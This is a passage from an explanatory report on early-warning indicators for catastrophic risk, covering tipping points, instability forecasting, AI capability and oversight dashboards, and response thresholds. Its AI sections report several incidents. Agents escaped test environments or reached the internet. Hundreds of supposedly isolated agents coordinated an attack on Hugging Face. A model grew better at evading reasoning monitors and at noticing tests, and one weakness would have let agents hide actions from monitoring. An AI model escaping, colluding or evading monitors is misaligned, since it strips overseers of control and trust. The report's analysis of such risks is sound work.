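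Researchers still disagree. Shin, Oh and colleagues (2025), in *Reconciled warning signals in observations and models imply approaching AMOC tipping point*, argue that observations and models both indicate the danger. *Limited impact of Greenland meltwater on abruptness and reversibility* notes that other recent work found mechanisms that should stabilise the circulation. It also reports that none of the latest generation of models the IPCC assessed showed an abrupt collapse this century, although the IPCC has become less confident in that finding. An assessor can reasonably treat the signals as a reason to monitor the circulation closely, but not as a basis for planning around 2065 or any other date.

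### When the signal fails

A sudden external shock, such as a large asteroid impact or the deliberate release of a pathogen, could push a healthy system out of its stable state without any warning sign in the system's earlier fluctuations.

Changes in the shocks can also look like a loss of resilience. If droughts start to last three years instead of one, harvests in consecutive years become more alike, and autocorrelation rises even if farmers recover as quickly as before.

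Another problem is that the theory assumes conditions change slowly enough for the system to keep up. Lohmann (2026), in *Predicting tipping points*, simulated a system under rapidly changing conditions and found that variance and autocorrelation rose clearly only long after it had passed the point of no return. The same could happen in the deep ocean, which responds slowly compared with the rise in greenhouse gas levels.

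Some transitions involve no slowing. *Critical speeding up as an early warning signal of regime switching* (Watson, 2019) describes valleys that become narrower and steeper before the ball escapes. Recovery then gets faster, and variance and autocorrelation fall. An analyst who expected them to rise before a transition would conclude that the system was becoming safer.

The signals can also give false alarms. *Systematically false positives in early warning signal analysis* (Jäger and Füllsack, 2019) identifies whole classes of systems that always show them despite having no tipping point. *Early warning signals* (2013) treats slowing down and abrupt shifts as separate phenomena that only partly overlap. Even a correct signal doesn't show what comes next. Simulations of the Greenland ice sheet have stable states in which only the northern or only the southern part survives, and slowing down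 alone wouldn't distinguish a shift to one of these states from the loss of the whole sheet.

Lohmann advises choosing the variable from realistic models and the physics of the feedback, then checking whether the signal appears in good observations. But he points out that the signals were attractive because they seemed to work without a realistic model, and confirming them requires one. Most social risk factors have neither a trusted model nor enough data. For example, an annual survey of trust in government that began in 1980 would have fewer than 50 observations today, which is less than one window in the main Pueblo analysis.

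### Forecasting political instability

Political scientists usually compare many countries to learn which conditions came before past crises, rather than looking for slowing down in one country. They can then check how often those conditions were present and no crisis followed.

The best-known model comes from the Political Instability Task Force, a research group funded by the US government. In *A Global Model for Forecasting Political Instability*, Goldstone, Bates and colleagues (2010) studied civil wars and democratic reversals that began from 1955 to 2003. The Journalist's Resource reports that they identified 141 episodes in countries with more than 500,000 people. They compared countries that became unstable with matched countries that had stayed stable, looking for differences two years before the onset.

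*A Global Model for Forecasting Political Instability* presents a model with only four variables: regime type, infant mortality, armed conflict in neighbouring countries and state-led discrimination against minorities. The model distinguished countries that became unstable from those that stayed stable with over 80% accuracy. Regime type was the strongest predictor, and the riskiest type was a partial democracy split into hostile factions. The paper concludes from this that institutions matter more than economic conditions, demography or geography.

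Goldstone and colleagues also tested the model on the years from 1995 to 2004, using only data from before each forecast, and it did well. In *The Future is a Moving Target*, Bowlsby, Chenoweth and colleagues (2020) tested it on other periods and found that its predictive power had peaked between 1995 and 2004 and was relatively poor afterwards. The Arab uprisings of 2011, which struck several long-lived autocracies, were only part of the reason. The causes of instability seem to change over time, so even a properly validated model can go out of date.

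ViEWS, a forecasting system run by Uppsala University and the Peace Research Institute Oslo, estimates each month how many people will die in armed conflict up to three years ahead. It makes these estimates for countries and, in Africa and the Middle East, for squares about 55 km across. Its developers publish the forecasts in advance, so anyone can compare them with what happens. They have also run competitions in which other teams forecast the same conflicts.

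A high score in such a comparison can be misleading because most wars under way this month will continue next month, so a forecast of no change is often hard to beat. New wars in countries that have been peaceful for years are difficult to forecast, and they matter most for prevention.

### Why most alarms are false

Suppose an event happens in 1% of country-years, and a warning system detects 80% of the events and gives a false alarm in 10% of the country-years without one. In 1,000 country-years there are 10 events, and the system detects 8. It also gives 99 false alarms in the other 990. Of the 107 alarms, 8 are correct, or about 7.5%.

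The alarm is still informative, since it raises the probability from 1% to 7.5%. Without an alarm, the probability falls to about 0.2%. Reducing false alarms would help more than detecting more events. If the false alarm rate fell from 10% to 1%, about 45% of alarms would be correct, whereas detecting every event at the original false alarm rate would raise that share only to about 9%.

The same arithmetic applies to the political instability model. The 141 episodes amount to about three a year. If roughly 130 countries qualified in an average year, about 2% of them became unstable each year. Suppose a model was 80% accurate, catching 80% of those cases and wrongly flagging 20% of the stable countries. Only about 8% of its warnings would be correct.

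A second alarm helps if it is independent of the first. In the original example, alarms from two independent systems with the same error rates would raise the probability from 1% to about 39%. Variance and autocorrelation from the same record aren't independent, because one unusual decade can raise both.

The problem is worse for existential catastrophes because they are rarer. Even Ord's estimate of one in six per century is only about 0.18% a year. With an 80% detection rate and a 10% false alarm rate, about 1.4% of alarms would be correct. If the true risk were a tenth of Ord's estimate, the figure would be about 0.14%.

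The 80% would also be a guess, because no existential catastrophe has happened yet, so researchers can measure only how often a system gives false alarms. They could estimate a detection rate from smaller disasters, but the Pueblo record gives some reason to doubt that it would hold for the largest.

If people act on an alarm and prevent the catastrophe, the result looks the same as a false alarm, so even a good warning system could lose support because it worked. A 1.4% chance of losing everything may still justify a response, depending on how burdensome that response would be.

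## Choosing indicators for advanced AI

Most data series on advanced AI cover only a few years, which is too short to test for slowing recovery. They can still show whether a feedback loop is getting stronger, but the assessor has to name the loop before looking for data. Assessors who start from the data tend to fill their dashboards with benchmark scores, because those are the easiest to find.

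### How to choose an indicator

In one feedback loop, AI speeds up the research that produces better AI. One indicator of this loop's strength is the share of research tasks that AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with little supervision) complete alone. The assessor also needs an indicator for the stabilising loop that counteracts it, such as how many people outside the company doing the research can inspect the work, because if AI's share of the research doubles, the danger depends heavily on whether the checking has kept up.

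The next step is to check each indicator for four weaknesses. It may be out of date, describing conditions several months before publication. It may lack independence, either because the company being judged produces it or because it uses the same data as another indicator on the dashboard. It may leave out important companies, countries or unreleased models. It may also be easy to game. For example, a company could raise the share of tasks its agents complete by giving them easier tasks. Almost every AI indicator has at least one of these weaknesses, so the dashboard should state the worst one next to the number.

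### METR's time horizons

The best-known capability series comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. Its 50% time horizon is the task length at which an AI agent succeeds on half its attempts, with length measured by how long a human expert takes. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how METR estimates it. Skilled contractors attempt tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and METR usually sets each task's length to the geometric mean of the times taken in successful attempts. An agent then attempts every task six times. METR fits an S-shaped curve relating the agent's success rate to task length, and the horizon is the length at which the curve crosses 50%.

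On 8 May 2026 METR added Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its time-horizon chart and warned that values above 16 hours were unreliable. The suite had too few tasks that long, so the horizon, the task length at which the model succeeds half the time, lay beyond most of the data. If a model succeeds on 80% of 16-hour tasks, its odds of success at that length are 4 to 1. Its horizon is 64 hours if each doubling of task length halves those odds, but about 170 hours if each doubling cuts them by only a third. METR would need longer tasks to tell which estimate is right.

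Revisions also matter more when the best models solve most of the task suite. In March, METR (2026) corrected a modelling mistake. The correction lowered the estimated time horizons of recent models by up to 20% but had less effect on earlier ones. In January, METR (2026) had changed its task suite and re-estimated 14 of 33 models, and the estimated doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89. An assessor who combines values from different editions could mistake a revision for a change in the pace of AI progress.

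METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published on 20 November, adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a work week, and that the length of task AI can complete doubles roughly every 3.6 months. The models did worse where success is a matter of judgement. METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the results useful, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026).

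The trend in AI time horizons is more reliable than their level. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty in the human completion times and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10%. But a systematic error in those times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way, so a reported horizon of 40 hours could be anything from 17 to 92 hours. A steady doubling time also doesn't necessarily mean steady progress. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that tasks of 2 and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI, which makes raising the horizon from 3 to 30 minutes much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

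METR's tasks are self-contained and have clear success criteria, unlike much real work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses company data to estimate that agents succeed 80% of the time on real tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, while benchmarks imply several hours. The OpenAI figure includes his adjustment for ambiguous tasks and faulty tools, but that adjustment is too small to explain the gap. The company data are more relevant to the research loop. The benchmark is still useful for judging misuse, since an attacker can choose a task that suits the AI.

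### The Epoch Capabilities Index and perplexity

Epoch AI, a research group, combines scores from dozens of benchmarks into its Epoch Capabilities Index. A statistical model jointly estimates each AI model's capability and each benchmark's difficulty, based on which models do well on which benchmarks. The index can therefore keep rising after the best models have mastered any one benchmark. Its scale is arbitrary: Epoch set Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so a model that scores 165 isn't 10% more capable than GPT-5.

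Epoch gave GPT-6 Astra a score of 167 on its index in September 2026. According to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), an article on the Russian site iXBT, the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since late 2024 on Epoch's figures, and 16.4 points a year since August 2025 on OpenAI's internal version.

These rates appear to agree with METR's trend. Naam reports that five points have corresponded to about one doubling of METR's 80% horizon, so 14 points a year means a doubling every 4.3 months, and 16.4 points means one every 3.7 months. But both series depend mostly on tasks with answers that software can check. If such tasks give a misleading picture of AI's abilities, both series will be wrong in the same direction, so an assessor should count them as roughly one piece of evidence.

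OpenAI has proposed perplexity as a common measure for all developers. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen, so lower is better. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, objects that it covers only pretraining, the first stage of training, and that companies divide text into units differently, which makes their scores hard to compare. By this measure GPT-5.2 was little better than GPT-4, released almost three years earlier, so monitoring perplexity alone would have missed most of the progress between them.

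### How much of the research AI does

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* acknowledges that public benchmarks can't show how much AI is speeding up its own development. An assessor needs data from inside AI companies to measure this.

Anthropic estimates in its R&D Automation Index that Claude led 26% of the company's research in August 2026. Anthropic's own models make the ratings, so some may be wrong. If the rater missed 10% of the work Claude led and wrongly credited Claude with 10% of the rest, a measured 26% would mean a true 20%. The same error rates would have put February's figure at 10% or more, but Anthropic reported under 1%. February's figure therefore rules out errors that large in August if the same model rated both months, but not if August was rated by a newer model that credits Claude more readily. Anthropic could settle this by having people rate a random sample from both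 months without seeing the models' ratings.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* reports that the share of two-to-four-hour research tasks that agents completed on their own rose from 23% to 46% between March and October 2026. OpenAI warns that its staff may have changed what they delegate, which could also affect the overall success rate. The rate ranged from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. If researchers split their requests equally between those two types of task, the average would be 52%. If they moved to three-quarters monitoring, it would rise to about 66% even if the agents had not improved at either.

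METR has made the only detailed outside check. Four of its researchers spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's data, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that the company is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before October 2025. On Anthropic's version of the Epoch index, the ratio of the new rate to the old was 1.9 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that this ratio ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. METR thinks AI caused most of the recent acceleration.

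Staff opinion is a much weaker guide. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that users of Anthropic's best internal model thought it made them about 12 times as productive. This could be consistent with METR if AI sped up only about 55% of the work. But the estimate comes partly from informal polls on Slack, and people are poor judges of how long a task would have taken without help.

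Outsiders can't check METR's estimate properly, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), said that publishing it would risk showing rivals how to go faster. That is a serious reason, but the redaction leaves everyone else relying on four people's reading of the data.

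The public numbers are also late. As thezvi points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the acceleration shows up most clearly in models that Anthropic hasn't released, so an index of public models can miss it for months. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR thought it plausible that Anthropic's models of 15 July had already crossed the company's own early warning threshold, but the review wasn't published until 5 November, 113 days later.

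*When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, says the available evidence depends almost entirely on patchy, voluntary releases by companies. OpenAI wants governments to make such reporting compulsory. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes several metrics, including capital's share of research spending, which would rise as companies spent more on computers relative to staff. Auditors could check this share from company accounts, so it would be harder to game than a self-rating. It would also rise if chips became more expensive, so it needs a price adjustment.

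### Adoption, computing power and jobs

Every two weeks, the US Census Bureau asks a large sample of firms in its Business Trends and Outlook Survey whether they have used AI in the previous two weeks. The Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis reported in August 2026 that the share of firms using AI had risen from 18% to 22% in eight months. In late 2025 the bureau broadened its question from AI used in producing goods or services to AI used in any business function, and the share jumped from about 10% to about 17%, so comparisons with figures from before the change would exaggerate the growth.

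The survey measures whether firms use AI, but assessing systemic risk requires knowing how much they depend on it. A shop that drafts one advertisement with a chatbot counts the same as a hospital that couldn't admit patients without AI. It would be better to ask firms how long they could keep operating if their AI supplier failed.

Testing people's skills without AI would directly measure one part of their dependence on it. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied doctors in Poland who had started using AI to find growths during colonoscopies. When the doctors worked without it, they found at least one growth in 22.4% of patients, compared with 28.4% before they started using AI. The study compared different patients in the two periods, so AI may not explain the whole fall. A hospital could repeat this measurement every year at little cost.

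For computing power, Epoch AI estimates the capacity of the largest AI data centres. In September 2026 it ranked xAI's Colossus 2 first, at about 946 megawatts. Concentration, however, depends on each company's share of total capacity, and a standard measure adds up the squares of those shares. Four equal companies score 0.25 (4 × 0.25²), while one company with 70% and three with 10% each score 0.52, even if the total capacity is the same. The shares also have to reflect who controls the computers, because some leading developers rent much of their capacity.

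The most useful labour series is the Stanford comparison of young workers' employment described earlier. It uses payroll records, so it is more timely than most official statistics, but the records come from one American payroll company.

### Why incident counts are not rates of harm

Two public collections track harm from AI. The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor uses software to find news articles and group those about the same event. The AI Incident Database uses cases that people submit and editors review. It held more than 1,000 cases by 2025, according to Grey and Segerie. Stanford's *AI Index Report 2025* counted 233 cases for 2024, 56% more than in 2023.

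That rise doesn't show that AI became 56% more harmful. The number of reports depends on three quantities:

*reports = uses of AI × harm per use × share of harms that someone reports*

Suppose use doubles, harm per use falls by a third, and growing press interest raises the share of harms that are reported by half. Reports would double (2 × ⅔ × 1.5 = 2), even though each use is safer. To calculate the rate of harm, an analyst needs the number of uses and an estimate of how many harms go unreported, and neither database has these figures. Counting incidents also gives a fake video the same weight as an attack on a power grid. The databases are therefore much more useful for learning how AI fails than for measuring how often.

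Compulsory reporting should catch cases that journalists miss. The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office without undue delay. Under the accompanying voluntary code of practice, they have two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm. The Act has a similar duty for high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, but a July 2026 amendment postponed the high-risk rules to December 2027 and August 2028. An incident counts as serious only if it directly or indirectly caused harm, so near misses can go unreported.

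### Measuring the delay before anyone knows

The deadlines in the EU code start when a company learns that its model was involved, which may be long after the event. On 18 June 2026, OpenAI's agents accessed a portal of Medicare, the US health insurance programme for older people. OpenAI discovered this in August and notified the government on 10 September, 84 days after the access. Depending on the date in August, OpenAI took 44 to 74 days to detect the access and another 10 to 40 to notify the government. A five-day reporting rule would have cut the total by 5 to 35 days, but it would not have sped up detection, which was the longer delay.

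Such delays make recent incident counts far too low. If 30 incidents happened evenly over July, August and September, and each took 84 days to come to light, someone counting on 30 September would find only two or three. The quarter would look much safer than the one before it, whose incidents would all have come to light by then.

The breach of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, came to light faster. OpenAI's agents carried out the attack on 11–13 July 2026, during a security evaluation. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, four days before OpenAI concluded that its own agents were probably responsible. METR's investigation, published in August, found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. OpenAI did not promptly detect what its agents were doing, despite the scale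 of their activity.

An average delay calculated from known cases will be too short, because it leaves out incidents that neither the victim nor the developer has noticed. Two cases are also too few to establish a trend, but they do show what to record for every incident: when it began, when the developer found out, when the developer told those affected, and who noticed first.

### Whether oversight is keeping up

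Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that Anthropic has promised six METR staff "employee-like" access to its premises and researchers. The number of people with this access is easy to track, but it doesn't measure what they can see or publish, and the access still depends on company policy.

OpenAI's recorded staff time on safety and alignment rose by 77% between January and September 2026. Staff time measures effort, which can rise while oversight gets worse. OpenAI's safety report on GPT-6.2 Astra, quoted by thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, found that in some tests the model was better than its predecessor at evading monitors that read its written reasoning. The model also showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested, which makes good behaviour in a test less reassuring.

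A more useful indicator would be the share of staged sabotage attempts that a company's monitors catch. Outsiders would have to design the attempts and keep them the same from one model to the next. Otherwise, a company could improve its score by making the attempts more obvious.

### A worked dashboard

The dashboard pairs each loop with the best available figure. Several rows describe the research loop because it has the most data, though it may not be the most dangerous.

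| Loop | Indicator | Latest value | Publisher | Frequency | Known flaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI research | 50% time horizon | About one work week (November 2026) | METR | Irregular | Level could be off by a factor of two; weak on judgement |
| AI research | Epoch Capabilities Index | 167, GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | Epoch AI | After major releases | Misses unreleased models |
| AI research | R&D that Claude leads | 26% (August 2026) | Anthropic | Irregular | Anthropic's models make the ratings |
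| AI research | Agents' success on 2–4 hour research tasks | 46% (October 2026) | OpenAI | Irregular | Mix of tasks can change |
| Outside checks on research (stabilising) | METR staff promised access to Anthropic | 6 (November 2026) | Mother Jones | None | Company can withdraw access |
| Shared models and dependence | US firms using AI | 22% (mid-2026) | Census Bureau | Two weeks | Counts use, not dependence |
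| Concentration of compute | Largest AI data centre | 946 megawatts (September 2026) | Epoch AI | Irregular | Shows size, not market share |
| Lost bargaining power | Employment gap for exposed workers aged 22–25 | 19% (August 2026) | Stanford | Irregular | One payroll company; disputed cause |
| Harm from AI in use | Cases in the AI Incident Database | Over 1,000 (2025) | AI Incident Database | Continuous | No count of uses |
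| Detection and repair (stabilising) | Days from access to official notice | 84 (Medicare, 2026) | Calculated from the case dates | None | One case |

Three of these figures exist only because Anthropic or OpenAI chose to publish them or give outsiders access, and either company could stop. The assessor should record a missed update as a change in oversight rather than just carry the old number forward.

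### What EU law means by systemic risk

The AI Act defines systemic risk as a risk specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models, meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The risk must significantly affect the EU market, either through the models' reach or through harm to health, safety, security, rights or society. It must also be able to spread widely through products built on the models.

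This is narrower than a systemic risk factor for existential catastrophe because the risk has to come from the most advanced models, which excludes great-power hostility, the loss of skilled staff, and smaller models in wide use. It is also broader, because a significant effect on the European market can be far less severe than a global catastrophe.

Hacker and colleagues propose four criteria instead: the scale of the harm, whether it is collective and exceeds the sum of individual harms, whether it may be irreversible, and whether it can cascade in ways that are hard to predict. Irreversibility matters most for existential risk, but the Act's definition doesn't mention it. They also think the EU's Digital Services Act identifies systemic risk better. It covers platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, so it measures reach, which is a closer proxy for dependence than training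 compute.

The number of models that the EU classifies as posing systemic risk is a poor indicator, because it would rise as training runs grew even if no institution had become more dependent on AI.

### Loops without a usable indicator

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than 100 experts and chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, describes an "evaluation gap" in which pre-release test results don't reliably predict how useful or dangerous a system will be in practice. It adds that developers have commercial reasons to keep important information private. Policymakers therefore face what it calls an evidence dilemma. If they act early, they may choose measures that don't work, but if they wait for better evidence, the harm may come first.

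Better tests would improve the rows on capability, but several loops have no adequate data. In the competition loop, nobody publishes a consistent record of how long each developer tests a model before release, so an assessor can see companies weaken their written commitments but not whether they also cut testing. Two or three dates per model would be enough to start such a record.

In the bargaining-power loop, the Stanford series covers part of the link from AI to jobs. The next link, from less need for workers to a decline in workers' political influence, has no indicator. The share of government revenue that comes from taxes on wages might serve as one, because it would show how much a state still depends on its people's work. However, it would also change whenever a government changed its tax rates.

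Monitoring the shared-model loop requires a register of which AI models hospitals, banks and power companies use for essential work. Without one, nobody can say how many of them would fail together. The ability to carry on by hand has a stabilising effect, but nobody measures it regularly either. An organisation could test it by switching its AI off for a day and recording what stopped.

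## Deciding what a warning should trigger

A warning is useful only if somebody acts on it. That requires deciding in advance what reading counts as a warning (the threshold), who must respond (the owner), what they will do, and when they will stop. For example, a country that imports grain could decide that when its reserves fall below 60 days' consumption, the agriculture minister must buy more abroad until reserves have stayed above 90 days for six months. Setting the stopping point higher than the starting point keeps the purchases from starting and stopping with every shipment.

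### The bank capital buffer

Bank regulators already work this way. When lending has grown unusually fast, they can make banks hold extra shareholders' capital, called a countercyclical buffer, so that banks can absorb losses and keep lending after the boom ends. The main indicator is the credit-to-GDP gap, which is how far private debt, as a percentage of GDP, exceeds its long-term trend. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision's *Guidance for national authorities operating the countercyclical capital buffer* (2010) converts the gap into a suggested buffer:

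*buffer = 2.5% × (gap − 2) ÷ 8, for gaps between 2 and 10 percentage points*

The buffer is a percentage of a bank's risk-weighted assets, a total in which riskier loans count for more. It is zero for gaps below 2, rises evenly to 2.5% at a gap of 10 and stays there for larger gaps, so a gap of 6 gives 1.25%. Each country names an authority, which normally decides on the buffer every quarter. Banks get up to 12 months' notice of an increase, but a cut takes effect immediately.

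The committee checked the gap against 24 past banking crises. In 19 of them, including all nine that the committee classed as very severe, the gap averaged more than 2 in the year before the crisis. In Britain it passed 2 in late 2004, three years before the crisis. But the committee chose the upper threshold of 10 so that the buffer would have reached its maximum before major crises like these, which makes the fit look better than a real forecast would. The gap also missed Germany in 2007, where it averaged −11, because German banks lost money on foreign lending.

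In *The credit-to-GDP gap and countercyclical capital buffers*, Drehmann and Tsatsaronis (2014) compared six indicators of banking crises in 26 countries. The credit-to-GDP gap was the best single predictor two to five years ahead, while the share of income spent on debt payments was better over shorter periods. In emerging economies, the gap was barely better than chance more than three years ahead, though the sample included at most ten crises. Giese, Andersen and colleagues found that the gap had given advance warning of past British banking trouble, but cautioned that it might not do so in future.

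Regulators also use judgement because the formula can set the buffer too low before a crisis or keep it too high during one. Japan's gap was about 12 three years before its 1992 crisis but had fallen to 2.5 by the final year, so the formula would have removed almost the whole buffer just before banks needed it. But Britain's gap kept rising after its crisis began, partly because GDP was falling, and reached 24 in early 2009. The formula would have kept the buffer at its maximum while banks were losing money.

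The trend is uncertain too. Kauko and Tölö (2019), in *On the long-run calibration of the credit-to-GDP gap*, used almost 150 years of data from 15 countries and found that the gap predicted crises best when the trend was much less smooth than Basel's. Regulators in Europe therefore combine the formula with other data and their own assessment, which the ECB (2019) calls "guided discretion". The Bank of England, for example, had 18 core indicators in 2014. Discretion makes it easier for regulators to give in to banks that don't want to raise capital, so the Basel rules require authorities to publish the gap and explain their decisions.

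### Setting a threshold when the costs are unequal

Responding to a warning is worthwhile if the expected loss it prevents is greater than its cost:

*probability of catastrophe × share of the loss prevented × size of the loss > cost of responding*

Suppose a catastrophe would do 1,000 times as much harm as the response, and the response would prevent half of the catastrophe's harm. Responding then makes sense whenever the probability of catastrophe is above 0.2%. The alarm system in the earlier example is right only 1.4% of the time, but that is well above the threshold, so its warnings would justify a response.

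The same reasoning helps to choose between a strict threshold and a sensitive one. In a hypothetical set of 1,000 yearly readings, 10 come before a catastrophe. A strict threshold catches 5 of those 10 and gives 20 false alarms, while a sensitive one catches 9 and gives 198. The sensitive threshold catches 4 more but gives 178 more false alarms, so it is the better choice if catching one catastrophe is worth more than about 45 false alarms.

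Analysts often don't know how policymakers would weigh missed crises against false alarms. *Evaluating EWIs*, a guide to testing early warning indicators, considers only thresholds that catch at least two-thirds of crises and picks the one with the fewest false alarms per correct warning. Missing up to a third of crises is reasonable for banking crises, since countries recover from them, but that standard would be far too lenient for existential catastrophes, because even one would be permanent.

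False alarms still matter when the stakes are this high, because people stop responding to warnings. Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter (2009) found that expected deaths from American tornadoes were 12% to 29% higher where the false-alarm ratio was one standard deviation higher. If, in the example above, lost trust meant that a response prevented only 5% of the loss instead of 50%, the probability needed to justify responding would rise from 0.2% to 2%, and the alarm that is right 1.4% of the time would no longer be worth acting on.

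The cost of a false alarm depends on the response it triggers, and choosing a cheaper response is often easier than improving the forecast. Drehmann and Tsatsaronis cite estimates that an extra percentage point of bank capital lowers GDP by 0.1% to 0.2%. A full 2.5% buffer would therefore lower GDP by about 0.25% to 0.5%, a small enough loss that a country can afford to impose the buffer unnecessarily sometimes.

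### Graduated responses and single tripwires

The Basel formula graduates the response, so a small measurement error has a small effect. If the gap is really 5 but the authority measures it as 6, the buffer is about 0.3 percentage points too high. With a single tripwire at 6, the same error would trigger the full response when none was due.

In January 2020, the World Health Organization's emergency committee could only recommend for or against declaring an international emergency over the new coronavirus. Its members were split on 23 January and suggested that the organisation consider an intermediate level of alert. They recommended the declaration a week later. Many governments then did little until March, because the declaration didn't commit them to any particular action. Rules that came into force in September 2025 added a higher level, the "pandemic emergency", but not the intermediate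 one.

A tripwire is better when a partial response would be useless, or when the people responsible will be under pressure to explain the reading away. For example, if an AI agent escapes its test environment, the developer should stop that run at once and debate how serious the escape was afterwards. A developer could also combine the two approaches, adding outside testing and tightening access as a model's capabilities grow, while keeping an automatic stop for an escape.

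### What AI companies and governments did in 2026

OpenAI paused training twice in 2026 after its models got past restrictions, and it decided for itself when to restart. In August, Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that the company had paused frontier training and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its test environment. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, the company stopped one kind of training for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August.

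The second pause lasted 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. It followed an incident in September in which a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of its research systems, and some reached the live internet through previously unknown software flaws. OpenAI fixed the flaws, restricted internet access and resumed training on 1 October. It said the tests had revealed no easy way for agents to get online without its monitors noticing, which does not rule out ways that would take an agent some effort.

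OpenAI announced the restart 22 days after it happened. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that METR and another evaluator, Redwood Research, had separately found weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems in a review earlier in the year. One weakness would have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the evaluators it had patched every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

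On 1 September, OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra Critical for cybersecurity, the first of its models to reach that level. This is the closest of the 2026 cases to a Basel-style trigger, because OpenAI had defined the levels in advance. Under the 2025 version of its framework, a High rating requires safeguards before release, and a Critical rating also requires them during development. OpenAI limited Astra's full cyber capabilities to a small group of testers and began releasing a restricted version two days later.

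On 29 September, President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* reports that the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. It has no legal force, so a company could simply abandon it, which it can't do with Illinois's audit law. But even a compulsory audit won't trigger a response unless someone is required to act on a bad result.

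Four days before the accord, the United States announced a channel with China for AI incidents, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. A channel like this could stop one government from mistaking the other's runaway AI system for a deliberate attack. It works only if the government that has lost control of its system notices the problem and is willing to admit it.

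| Response | Who decides | On whose evidence | Force |
|---|---|---|---|
| August pause | OpenAI | OpenAI's | Voluntary |
| September pause | OpenAI | OpenAI's | Voluntary |
| Astra's Critical rating | OpenAI | OpenAI's | Company policy |
| White House accord | The companies that signed | The companies' and an outside auditor's | Voluntary |
| US–China incident channel | Each government | Each government's | Diplomatic |

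The pauses show that a leading developer will sometimes stop work even when stopping sets it back. But a company that sets its own threshold can also move it, as Anthropic did when it dropped its pause pledge. The weakest part of OpenAI's process was its rule for resuming training. In September it said it would resume when it was confident in additional safeguards, a condition outsiders can't check. A firmer rule would be to restart only after an outside team had confirmed the fixes and failed to break out within a set time.

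### Bodies with a mandate for catastrophic risk

The US Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act, which became law in December 2022, requires the Department of Homeland Security and the Federal Emergency Management Agency to assess catastrophic and existential risks over the next 30 years. The research organisation RAND published the resulting *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* in October 2024. It covers AI, nuclear war, pandemics, climate change, asteroids and supervolcanoes, and concludes that overall risk has been rising and will probably keep rising over the next decade.

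The assessment is organised by hazard, so it has no separate entries for conditions such as great-power hostility, and it sets no thresholds. The Act does require the government to include a strategy for meeting people's basic needs in its emergency plans and to test that strategy in an exercise. These requirements are closer to a response than the assessment is, but they don't specify which reading should trigger the plans.

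In the UN's Pact for the Future (2024), governments agreed that the Secretary-General should draw up procedures for convening "emergency platforms" in response to complex global shocks. A platform would bring governments and agencies together for a limited time, but could not order a government to do anything.

Asteroid monitoring has the clearest rules. The International Asteroid Warning Network issues a warning if an object larger than about 10 metres has more than a 1% chance of hitting Earth. In January 2025 the asteroid 2024 YR4 passed that threshold, and the network notified governments. The estimated chance of impact peaked at about 3% in February, then fell almost to zero within a week as astronomers refined the orbit. Everyone involved expected most such warnings to end this way, so nobody had to defend issuing it. Astronomers have an advantage over people who monitor risk factors,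 though, because further observations soon show whether an asteroid will hit.

### When the response is the danger

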